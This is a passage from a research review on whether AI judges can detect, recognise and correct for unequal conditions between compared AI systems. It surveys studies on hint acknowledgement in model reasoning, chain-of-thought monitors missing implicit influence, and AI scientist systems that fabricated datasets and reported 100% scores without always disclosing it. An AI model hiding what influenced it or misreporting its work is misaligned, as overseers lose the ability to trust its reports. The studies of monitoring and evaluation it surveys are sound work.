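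Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had compressed or watermarked (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text). They used 25 prompts, with an average of ten outputs per prompt from each version, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The median power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4%. Replacing the model altogether was easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, power was 100% except for pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

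They then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was (a distance of 0.03 for both). The way a company hosts a model can therefore change its outputs about as much as switching to another developer's model, so the size of a difference doesn't show what caused it.

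Cai and colleagues had much less success with the same test. On smaller models, its power to detect compression stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. It worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the outputs came from the compressed version. The search tool that works for one question in five causes the same problem, because altering a fifth of the outputs produces only a fifth of the total variation distance that altering all of them would.

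The test can also detect differences that don't matter. Cai and colleagues note that outputs from the same model can differ considerably between hosting systems, even when the host is a reputable company. They sent 100 prompts to several hosted models and to local copies, all set to choose the most probable token each time, and no hosted output exactly matched the local one. A positive result is good evidence that something differed, but the cause may be an ordinary software difference.

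Very small changes become detectable with a close enough reference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's output with that of a trusted copy given the same prompt and the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices during generation. More than 98% of tokens then match. The method almost perfectly separated a heavily compressed model from the original within 300 tokens, about the length of a short email. Model Equality Testing needed around 250 outputs from each version to reach its 77.4% detection rate.

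Even identical settings can produce different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, and produced 80 different outputs. They also had trouble detecting an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one model, because running it on two types of chip also caused variation.

DiFR checks whether outputs fit a declared setup. If a candidate secretly had the refund policy, its answers would probably fit the declared prompt badly, but DiFR wouldn't reveal that the policy was the reason. It also requires a copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. A judge working from a standard template has neither a copy of the model nor a large sample of outputs, so it can't use any of these tests.

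### Do candidates mention what they were given?

A candidate might reveal its condition by writing something like "according to the policy I was given". The best evidence on how often models do this comes from experiments with hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether it mentions the hint.

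*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six types of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as grader, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

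DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a grader that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Because the two figures differ so much for the same model, neither reliably shows how often a candidate would mention a document or an instruction in an ordinary test.

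An output-only judge usually sees the final answer without the reasoning, and models mention hints much less often in the answer than in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. They appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A judge reading only the answers would have found a possible acknowledgement of the hint in about a third of all cases, and in none of the 819 cases from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The word search is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons.

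Hints that point to wrong answers also differ from most advantages a candidate might have in a comparison. Young's *Lie to Me* cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treated documents and worked examples like helpful hints, they would rarely disclose the advantages that evaluators most need to know about. But the study covers only one model, and an assistant has more reason to cite a refund policy to a customer than to cite a hint in a puzzle.

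Models may be less likely to mention framing. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added passing remarks to prompts, such as a comment that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When a remark had changed the model's behaviour, they had a GPT-5-based monitor read the model's reasoning. For everyday choices such as which flight to book, the monitor detected the influence only 16% of the time. That fell to 5% when they added a system prompt like those developers might use to reduce bias, even though the remarks still changed the models' choices. The monitor did much better on open-ended coding tasks. In every case it had access to the model's reasoning, or a summary of it for the Claude models, and was told which remark to look for.

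## What judges miss when the conditions are hidden

The experiments closest to judging under hidden conditions keep the output the same and change only what else the judge reads, such as a source document or the logs of the work. They measure how much a judge misses without that material.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues had each judge read every output twice, once with the source material and once without it. The model, the prompt and the scoring stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the source or from chance.

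One example comes from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers by AI assistants that retrieve passages before replying, in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't allow it to determine the cost, although the first gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, possibly rising to 400 or 500. A judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. The answer was fluent and cautious, and a good assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. When the judge also read the passages, it flagged the answer and cited the price range.

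The researchers then gave three judges 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of which contained marked errors. The F1 score below combines the share of the marked text that a judge quoted with the share of its quotations that fell on marked text. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
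| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three, did worse without the source than the mid-tier Gemini 2.5 Flash did with it, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much. In a second test, the judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they passed, ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and from 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Guessing would score 0.5. Three judges are too few to show that a much stronger model would do no better, and a model trained on the relevant facts could catch some errors without the source.

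Without the source, the judges flagged too much correct text. They marked 73% to 80% of the text in error-free RAGTruth answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% with the source. On a set of news summaries, Gemini found 93% of the incorrect sentences without the article but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer errors. A judge looking for unequal conditions it can't see could likewise flag almost every candidate.

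Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the output. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average where all the evidence was outside, and lowered it by 10 points where all of it was inside. The drop came from two sets of translations out of English, and the pattern is weaker without them. Reading the answer carefully was no substitute for the source. When the researchers added a check for contradictions within each answer, the share of errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%, because the answers contradicted their sources rather than themselves.

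Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the criterion they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the dates. Most of the precise quantities they derived from theory were wrong, but all three judges showed the basic gap between judging with the source and judging without it.

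Their count of how many more errors judges find with the source is less reliable, because it depends on how complaints are matched to marked errors. Under one method, the share of errors found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. Under another, which credited a judge for quoting the right text whatever its complaint, the share fell from 95% to 92%. The F1 and balanced accuracy figures use neither method.

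### Which extra material helps

Many evaluators already have a model answer for each question and might give it to the judge as a substitute for the source. On the news summaries, this lowered the judge's precision, the share of flagged sentences that were actually wrong. Precision was 54% with no extra material and 74% with the article, but it fell to 58% when the judge also received a correct summary written by a person, which removed 82% of the gain from the article. A good summary leaves out most of an article, and the judge seemed to treat whatever the reference left out as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped even more than the source text did.

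For each claim in an answer, the researchers gave the judge only the three most closely related source sentences, which together made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, but its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Selecting sentences this way works when a claim and its evidence concern the same subject. It might miss the relevant line in a system prompt, because a word limit or an instruction to be neutral needn't resemble anything in the answer.

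The judge raised more false alarms when it had the wrong source than when it had none. It raised 20.9 per error-free answer with the source for a different question, 12.4 with no source, and 7.5 with the right source.

Another of their experiments hid instructions from the judge, much as a standard template hides the system prompt. The researchers took 300 responses to requests with checkable requirements, such as a length or a keyword, and removed those requirements from the requests shown to the judge. The model that had written each response then revised it based on the judge's complaints. The revisions broke 66 requirements and fixed 28, so the share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points. When the researchers told the model to revise without sending it any complaints, the share rose by 5.9 points. The experiment was exploratory, but two repeats gave almost the same loss.

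A larger run, in which the judge saw only the response, helps explain the damage. Revision broke 331 requirements, and in 185 of those cases the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. In a pairwise comparison, a judge could likewise mark a candidate down for obeying an instruction the judge can't see. An assistant with a 30-word limit might lose to one without it because the judge mistakes its short answers for poor work.

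### Faults that appear only in the logs

Some evaluators deliberately withhold the record of a candidate's work from the judge. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks for AI agents, the judge receives the task, the output, a log of what the agent changed and the grading criterion, but not the steps the agent took. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is also one of the candidates. Hiding the steps reduces the risk that it favours its own work, but also hides how the agent reached its result.

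Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured what such a record adds. They studied "AI scientists", systems that design experiments, run them and write up the results as a paper. They looked for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and trying several methods but reporting only the one with the best test result. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the fault, rules for spotting it, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

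| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Data leakage became the easiest fault to detect because the code shows whether the training set contained test examples. Luo and colleagues created leakage cases by editing the code and logs of existing projects, so the papers may have contained no sign of leakage. A judge can detect selective reporting when the logs list experiments that the paper omits.

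Selective reporting is also the fault most like an unequal budget, because a system that tried many methods and reported the best one had more attempts than its paper shows. Given only the paper, the judge caught 32% of these cases and raised false alarms on 25% of the projects without the fault. Adding the logs and code raised the share it caught to 67%, and false alarms only to 27%. The judge still missed a third of the cases, even though it had a description of what to look for.

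The AI scientists also took shortcuts that nobody had planted. In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled a fifth of the test examples, so the expected score for an honest method was at most about 80%. One system twice reported 100%. In these and several other runs, it had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that an AI reviewer with only the manuscript could not tell if a system had fabricated all of its ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes).

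A judge can also appear to detect hidden faults when it doesn't. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. But it flagged the original, correct versions just as often, because it was reading identical text. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

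A judge that sees the right evidence may still overlook a difference it wasn't told to look for. In another version, the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or made without an eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

More evidence doesn't always help a judge that is looking for faults. In *Claw-Eval*, a judge with a full transcript of each agent's work missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it was also given the server's complete logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The judge may have failed to use evidence that was already in the transcript.

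### When the record has gaps

An informed judge relies on a record kept by someone else, and it may rely on that record too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. Each faulty answer cited an RFC that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents but no statement that one replaced the other, so they had to work out that the older one was obsolete. The researchers then deleted half the entries from a record of replacements and showed the judges a line from it. For 24 faulty answers, the record wrongly listed the old document as in force.

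| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it. When the line was reworded to "no replacement recorded", which was true, they still missed most of the cases the record had made them miss. A warning that the record was incomplete helped three of the judges much more, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of 48 valid documents obsolete with the warning and none without it.

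The reply format had kept one judge, Gemini, from reporting some of the problems it detected. When Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faulty answers. The other three judges used it on three or fewer.

The test covers one type of error in one collection of documents, but evaluation logs can have similar gaps. If a log lists the documents each candidate received and omits one that only B had, a judge might trust the log even when B's answers show signs of that document.

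### When a judge ranks worse work higher

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) generated all the outputs with one model, GPT-4o-mini, under about 30 different instructions. Some instructions were to do the task faithfully or in a particular style, and others were to distort the content or make little effort. The tasks were translations, summaries and peer reviews from ten datasets. GPT-4o-mini also judged the outputs in pairs, with or without the original text.

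Without the original text, the judge gave the distorted or low-effort work higher average scores on three of the ten datasets. The researchers measured the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A negative value means the worse work scored higher.

| Dataset | Without the original text | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Book translations | −0.62 | 3.50 |
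| Very short news summaries | −0.28 | 3.39 |
| Peer reviews | −1.69 | 0.26 |

A distorted summary can read as well as an accurate one, so a judge without the article has little reason to reject it. On another news dataset, the judge gave summaries with altered facts 0.672 without the article and 0.324 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even with the article, it gave summaries that invented a conspiracy theory 0.703, far above the 0.234 it gave summaries written by people.

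GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and stronger judges may be harder to fool. When Robertson and Koyejo used Llama-3.3-70B to judge a sample of the book translations, it slightly preferred the faithful ones even without the original. Still, the outputs differed only because their instructions did, so this is a rare test of a judge comparing candidates under unequal conditions. Robertson and Koyejo measured which output the judge preferred but did not ask it whether the instructions differed.

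### From finding errors to noticing unequal conditions

These experiments make the problem look harder than it is in one way, because they test for faults, such as a skipped eligibility check, that matter even if the reply stays the same. An unequal condition matters to the verdict only if it changes the outputs. But most of the experiments also make the problem look easier, because the judge was asked to find faults and often given a description of them in advance, while an ordinary pairwise judge is asked only which answer is better.

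Robertson and Koyejo came closest to asking a judge about the conditions. They showed GPT-4o-mini two responses and asked whether they seemed to come from the same source. Scores based on this question separated faithful from distorted work on all ten datasets, though only weakly for peer reviews. This suggests that even a small model can compare the sources of two texts when asked. But responses about two different articles are much easier to tell apart than two answers to the same question, one of them from a candidate that had an extra page of information.

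An unequal condition may leave no error for the judge to find. In the refund example, B's answers were good because B had the shop's policy. If the shop also gave the judge that policy as source material, the judge would probably find more of A's mistakes and favour B by a wider margin. To detect that only B had received the policy, the judge would still need to see what each assistant was given.

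## Whether judges recognise an unfair comparison when it is described to them

If the shop tells the judge that B had the refund policy and A did not, the judge no longer has to infer the difference from the answers, but it still has to recognise that the difference makes the comparison unfair. That should be easier than detecting a hidden condition. The best evidence comes from tests in which models look for weaknesses in scientific experiments that are described to them.

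### Pairs of experiments with one planted flaw

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) showed models two versions of the same planned experiment and asked which was more methodologically sound. One version described an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was a copy with a single planted flaw. The benchmark has 1,858 such pairs, drawn from 981 papers that three leading conferences had selected for special presentation.

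To make a pair, a language model first lists the facts of the experiment, such as its data, tuning, controls and metrics, and marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified. It turns the list into a proposal, then plans a flaw and edits the proposal to introduce it. Other model calls check each pair and reject it if the original misreports the paper, if one experiment could satisfy both descriptions, if nobody could see the flaw without the source paper, or if odd wording reveals which version was edited.

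The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of them, or roughly 20 words. A judge that sees both versions can find the changed passage fairly easily, but working out how the change affects the experiment is harder.

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types, two of which closely match this report's subject. One is the unfair comparison, in which one method, model or condition gets an advantage such as more tuning, more information, a stronger prompt or a more favourable scoring rule. The other is the confounded comparison, which accounts for 20.5% of the pairs. The shop's first refund test would fit either type. The other types include data leakage and metrics that don't match the claim. The headline scores pool all eight types, so they don't show whether unfair comparisons are easier or harder to recognise than the rest.

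In one pair, the edited version presents an unfair comparison as a fair one. The experiment compares a neural network that classifies images directly with a system that first detects concepts people can name, then feeds them to a small classifier. The edited version limits the neural network to the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the small classifier, and describes this as keeping the comparison fair. But the limit ignores the second system's concept detectors, so the neural network has to do the whole task with only as many parameters as the other system uses for its last step. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had no trouble judging this pair correctly.

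### How often the models chose the sound design

Each model judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors.

Two features of the benchmark make these scores understate the models' ability. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders, which lowers every model's score, especially for models on the panel. Some of the planted flaws are also debatable. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair, and judged whether the flaw was real and serious. After weighting for difficulty, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%). For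 most pairs that failed this check, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the method but didn't think it clearly made the experiment worse.

A perfect judge that had to guess on the other 14% would score about 90%, so Opus 5's 77.9% is closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. Doubtful pairs are also more common among the apparent failures. Reviewers accepted 66% of the pairs that three strong models had all failed, compared with 93% of those that at least two had solved.

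The flaws are probably hard for people to spot too. Reviewers preferred the original version in 59% of pairs before they learned which one it was. That isn't a fair measure of human ability, because the sample contained many pairs that strong models had got wrong, and reviewers could answer "unclear".

However, the models had help that an ordinary judge doesn't get, because their prompt included instructions to consider controls, internal validity and the soundness of the measurements. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a judge asked only for the better answer would raise these issues.

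Opus 5 and Fable 5 were among the newest models in the test. It has not yet included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, which may well do better, since scores have risen quickly from one model to the next.

Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series as Opus 5, had planted the flaws but was not good at recognising them. It chose the original in 66% of single presentations, and in both orders for only 43% of pairs. On 871 pairs, or 47% of the benchmark, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on 14% of pairs, and a judge choosing at random each time would be expected to do it on half.

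Ebadian and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6, the judge, had made the correct half of those split decisions by luck. They gave another model, Opus 4.7, a description of each planted flaw and asked whether the judge's reasoning had identified it. In 92% of the 871 cases, or about 800 pairs, Opus 4.6 had named the exact change and explained correctly why it did harm, yet it preferred the flawed design when the pair was shown in the other order.

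Models that gave different answers depending on the order of the designs were often right when the sound design came first, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Order also affected some models that answered correctly both times. The Opus models, for example, tended to reason for longer and report less confidence when the sound design came second.

Each model the researchers tested at several effort levels became more accurate as it wrote more before answering, though the gains shrank at the highest levels. The choice of model mattered more, since Opus 5 at its lowest effort level matched or beat most other models at their highest.

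### One description at a time

An evaluator usually has to judge whether a comparison is fair from a single description, without a second version to set beside it. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to that situation when they had models score each design alone, from 0 to 100. They used 1,000 of the pairs, had each design scored three times, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher average.

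The scoring guide explicitly required fairly matched conditions for the top band and placed designs with an unfair comparison between 30 and 49. Every model still scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had with single presentations of a pair. Opus 5 scored 68.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Writing a separate scoring guide for each experiment didn't close the gap.

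Even these scores overstate how well the judge detects flaws. If it gives the original 82 and the flawed design 81, the pair counts as correct, but nobody who saw only the 81 would suspect a problem.

A model's successes when scoring designs one at a time correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with its successes when comparing two designs, so scoring them singly wasn't just a harder version of the same test. A judge that has proved good at picking the fairer of two designs may therefore miss the same flaw when it reads one design alone.

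### Flaws that a judge notices and then excuses

Ebadian and colleagues read the model's reasoning behind wrong answers and found that it often mentioned the flaw but gave it too little weight. They describe seven patterns in how judges go wrong, but these are based on selected cases and so don't show how often such errors occur.

One way a judge can fail is by mistaking detail for rigour. A model noticed that the captions in one design leaked information they shouldn't have, called the leak minor, and preferred that design because it disclosed the leak and the other didn't specify its procedure. The same mistake could easily happen with comparisons of AI systems. Disclosing that only one candidate had a system prompt is more honest than saying nothing, but it doesn't make the conditions equal. A judge with this habit might trust the report more for its disclosure, without considering how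 the prompt affected the result.

Judges can also mistake convention for validity. One model favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field, and criticised the original design for being less standard. Many unequal conditions are also common practice. For example, companies often run their own models in their own coding tools, and a judge that has read hundreds of such comparisons may not flag another as unfair.

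Models also repeated the justification given for the flawed design as if it were evidence. This mistake is easy to make with the limit on the neural network's parameters, because the sentence that introduces this handicap describes it as a way to ensure fairness.

Some models contradicted themselves. One experiment compared systems by win rate, and the flawed version left certain failures out of the count. One model called this omission a red flag when it read the original first, but said it solved the problem perfectly when it read the original second. In other cases, a model criticised both designs without deciding which criticism mattered more, or applied a sound principle in the wrong direction. Some relied on false memories. One claimed to recall the published paper, misquoted it, and chose the flawed version because it matched the misquotation.

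### Telling the judge what to look for

Since the judges often knew what was wrong, a more specific question might help them pick out the flawed design. Ebadian and colleagues tried several such questions on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had judged incorrectly. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did better when told that one design contained a deliberately planted flaw and asked which one it was than when asked which design was sounder. Naming the type of flaw, such as "unfair comparison", produced the largest further gain for both.

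Opus 4.7 also improved considerably when it received separate critiques of each design, sorted by seriousness, with no mention of a planted flaw. It did best with all the help combined. Once Gemini knew the type of flaw, further help didn't improve its results. The researchers had picked these pairs partly because the same two models had failed some of them, so a second attempt might have gone better even without help, but that wouldn't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying only that there was one.

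Older models show a similar dependence on hints. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave ten models invented datasets and asked whether one thing caused another. The easiest version of one problem named the confound, told the model to adjust for it and asked whether the confound had reversed the apparent effect. The hardest version asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across 15 kinds of problem, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 60.7% of the available points on the easiest questions and 17.8% on the hardest. When the models could write and run code, o4-mini's score fell less, from 56.7% to 32.8%.

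Part of that drop may come from the grading. An easy question tells the model what to cover, and the graders reward answers that cover it. A model that allowed for the confound without mentioning it would lose points on the hardest version. Those lost points still matter here, because a judge that did the same with an unequal condition would leave the evaluator unaware of it.

Telling the judge that a flaw exists has a drawback that these gains don't show. In the experiment with planted flaws, exactly one of the two designs was always flawed, and the prompt said so. The model could pick the wrong design, but the experiment couldn't test whether it would report a flaw when neither design had one. An evaluator who wants to know whether a comparison was fair can't tell the judge beforehand that it is flawed.

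In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the procedure in a published paper on recognising gestures from drone video was free from data leakage. The system in the paper was about 99% accurate, but all the recordings came from six people, and the same people apparently appeared in both the training and the test data. All six models found the problem.

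The models had a good deal of guidance, since Varga's prompt named data leakage and directed them to the relevant parts of the paper. The test also used only one paper, so a model that reported leakage in every paper would have passed as easily as one that could tell good procedures from bad.

### A stricter prompt and a better judge

Only a test that includes sound work can tell those two models apart. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each proposal kept the paper's hypothesis and planned experiments but left out the results. A proposal counted as sound if the conference's reviewers had given the paper a high average soundness score, and as unsound if the average was low. The researchers excluded papers with middling scores and those on which reviewers disagreed.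 Twelve models then rated each proposal high or low.

With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. Ho and colleagues then told them to answer "low" unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. Approvals of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound ones fell from 91.8% to 36.1%.

| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
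|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 10.9% | 96.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 27.8% | 97.2% | 66.4% |
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 19.9% | 91.8% | 36.1% |

The table gives the share of each group that the model approved. GPT-5.4 was the hardest of the twelve models to fool with the standard prompt. With the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal in the benchmark, so its answers no longer distinguished between the groups.

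One can think of a model as scoring each proposal and approving those above a threshold. If the prompt only raises the threshold, the model rejects more proposals, both sound and unsound, but its scores don't change. To discriminate better, it would need scores that separate the two groups more clearly, so that it could reject more unsound proposals without also rejecting more sound ones. On average, the models approved sound proposals 17.8 percentage points more often than unsound ones with the standard prompt and 16.2 points more often with the strict prompt, so by this measure strictness made them no better at telling the two apart.

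The models differed in ways the average doesn't show. For Opus 4.6, the gap widened from 25 points to 39, but this may not mean its judgement improved. With the standard prompt, it approved most of what it was given, sound or not, which limited how large the gap could be. Moving the threshold nearer the middle could widen the gap even if the underlying scores stayed the same.

Another system that Ho and colleagues tested shows this. ScholarEval looks up related research and then gives a proposal a score out of 10, so anyone can change the approval threshold afterwards. On 396 proposals, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 cut approvals of unsound proposals from 97.2% to 65.7%, and approvals of sound ones from 99.3% to 73.3%. The gap between the two approval rates grew from about 2 percentage points to about 8, although every score stayed the same.

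The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, while the models saw only the plans, so Ho and colleagues had experts label 327 of the proposals from the same text the models read. The trade-off was much the same with these labels as with the reviewers' judgements. Switching from the standard prompt to the strict one cut the models' approvals of unsound proposals from 64.8% to 15.0%, but it also cut approvals of sound proposals from 91.1% to 32.5%.

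GPT-5.4 could recognise a gross error. The researchers replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the originals but only one of the altered versions. Giving one system an extra document or a longer prompt is a much subtler problem than testing a speech system on the wrong kind of data, so this result is little evidence of whether GPT-5.4 can recognise unequal conditions.

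The 74% figure is probably out of date for the best current models. Ho and colleagues tested nothing newer than the three models in the table, and Opus 5 has since scored far higher than Opus 4.6 on the planted flaws. Whatever the model's age, adding "be suspicious of unequal conditions" to a judge's instructions will probably help it catch more unfair comparisons, but an evaluator needs to try the same prompt on fair ones before concluding that the judge has improved.

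### An unfair comparison that three models approved

One of the unsound proposals, which resembles the refund test, was to compare FreeLM, a small language model, with GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on a set of language tasks. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the comparison was unfair because FreeLM had trained on data from the test tasks or similar ones, which gave it much more information than the other models. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all rated the proposal highly.

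The proposal contained enough information to find the problem, but in two separate places. The first experiment lists seven test tasks. A later one removes four datasets from FreeLM's training data to measure the effect, and two of them, MRPC and RTE, are among the seven test tasks. A reader who connects the two passages can see that FreeLM was normally trained on data for two of the tasks used to test it.

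Gemini called the other models strong and appropriate opponents and raised no concern about fairness. Opus 4.6 raised a concern only about size, because GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would give it an advantage over FreeLM, which has 0.3 billion. GPT-5.4 came closest to recognising the unfair comparison. It suggested that the format of the training data might give FreeLM an advantage in the test, and added that it couldn't verify whether the comparisons would be fully fair. It still cited the familiar benchmarks, the range of opponents and the number of experiments, and rated the proposal nearer to "high" than to "low", the only two answers the prompt allowed.

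Ho and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They suggest that models may recognise gaps in an experiment but give them too little weight beside its visible strengths. Ebadian and colleagues found the same pattern in the reasoning about planted flaws. An informed judge comparing AI systems A and B could face the same difficulty in a longer record, where each system's instructions are in a separate file and only one file includes the refund policy.

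## Whether judges correct their verdicts, and whether they say why

A judge that has read both system prompts and noticed that only B had the refund policy can ignore the difference, mark B down too little or too much, or reach the verdict that a fair test would have given.

### What correct allowance means

A judge makes the correct allowance if its verdict on unequal outputs matches the one it would have reached had both candidates worked under the same condition. If c is that shared condition, a judge that knows c_A and c_B should satisfy:

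J(x, y_A, y_B, c_A, c_B) = J(x, A(x, c), B(x, c))

Outputs vary from run to run, so the two sides can only match on average over many questions. That makes it possible to measure how much of an advantage the judge removes:

share removed = (uninformed win rate − informed win rate) / (uninformed win rate − equal-conditions win rate)

In the refund test, B won 70 questions with its advantage and 48 without it, a difference of 22. If a judge that has been told about the policy gives B 65 wins, it has removed 5 of those 22 extra wins, or 23% of the advantage. If it gives B 30 wins, it has removed 182%. If it gives B 74, the share removed is −18%, which means telling the judge made the result worse.

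The right total doesn't guarantee the right verdicts. A judge that reversed 22 of B's wins at random would also arrive at 48.

Sometimes the correct allowance favours the candidate that received more. If B's copy of the refund policy was out of date and made its answers worse, a judge that learns this should judge B more favourably. If a difference had no effect on the outputs, the judge should make no allowance. Most experiments cover only this last case, because it is easy to set up. The researcher attaches an invented label to a finished answer, so any change in the verdict is an error.

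### Swapping labels on unchanged answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of answers with a sentence about the origin of each, such as that response 1 was written in 2025 and response 2 in 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again. The answers stayed in the same order, so position bias can't explain a change of verdict. They took 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to factual questions on Reddit, and 100 from LitBench, a collection of short stories.

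Their first measure is the verdict shift rate. The paper's text defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but the table captions define it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two labellings. Suppose 40 of 100 verdicts change to follow the label and 10 change against it. The first definition gives 50% and the second gives 30 points. Some published values are negative, which a share can't be, so the published values must use the captions' definition. A shift of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 verdicts in 100 changed.

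The second measure is the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of the judge's written explanations that mention the label. The table shows both measures for the date labels. Positive shifts favour the answer labelled 2025.

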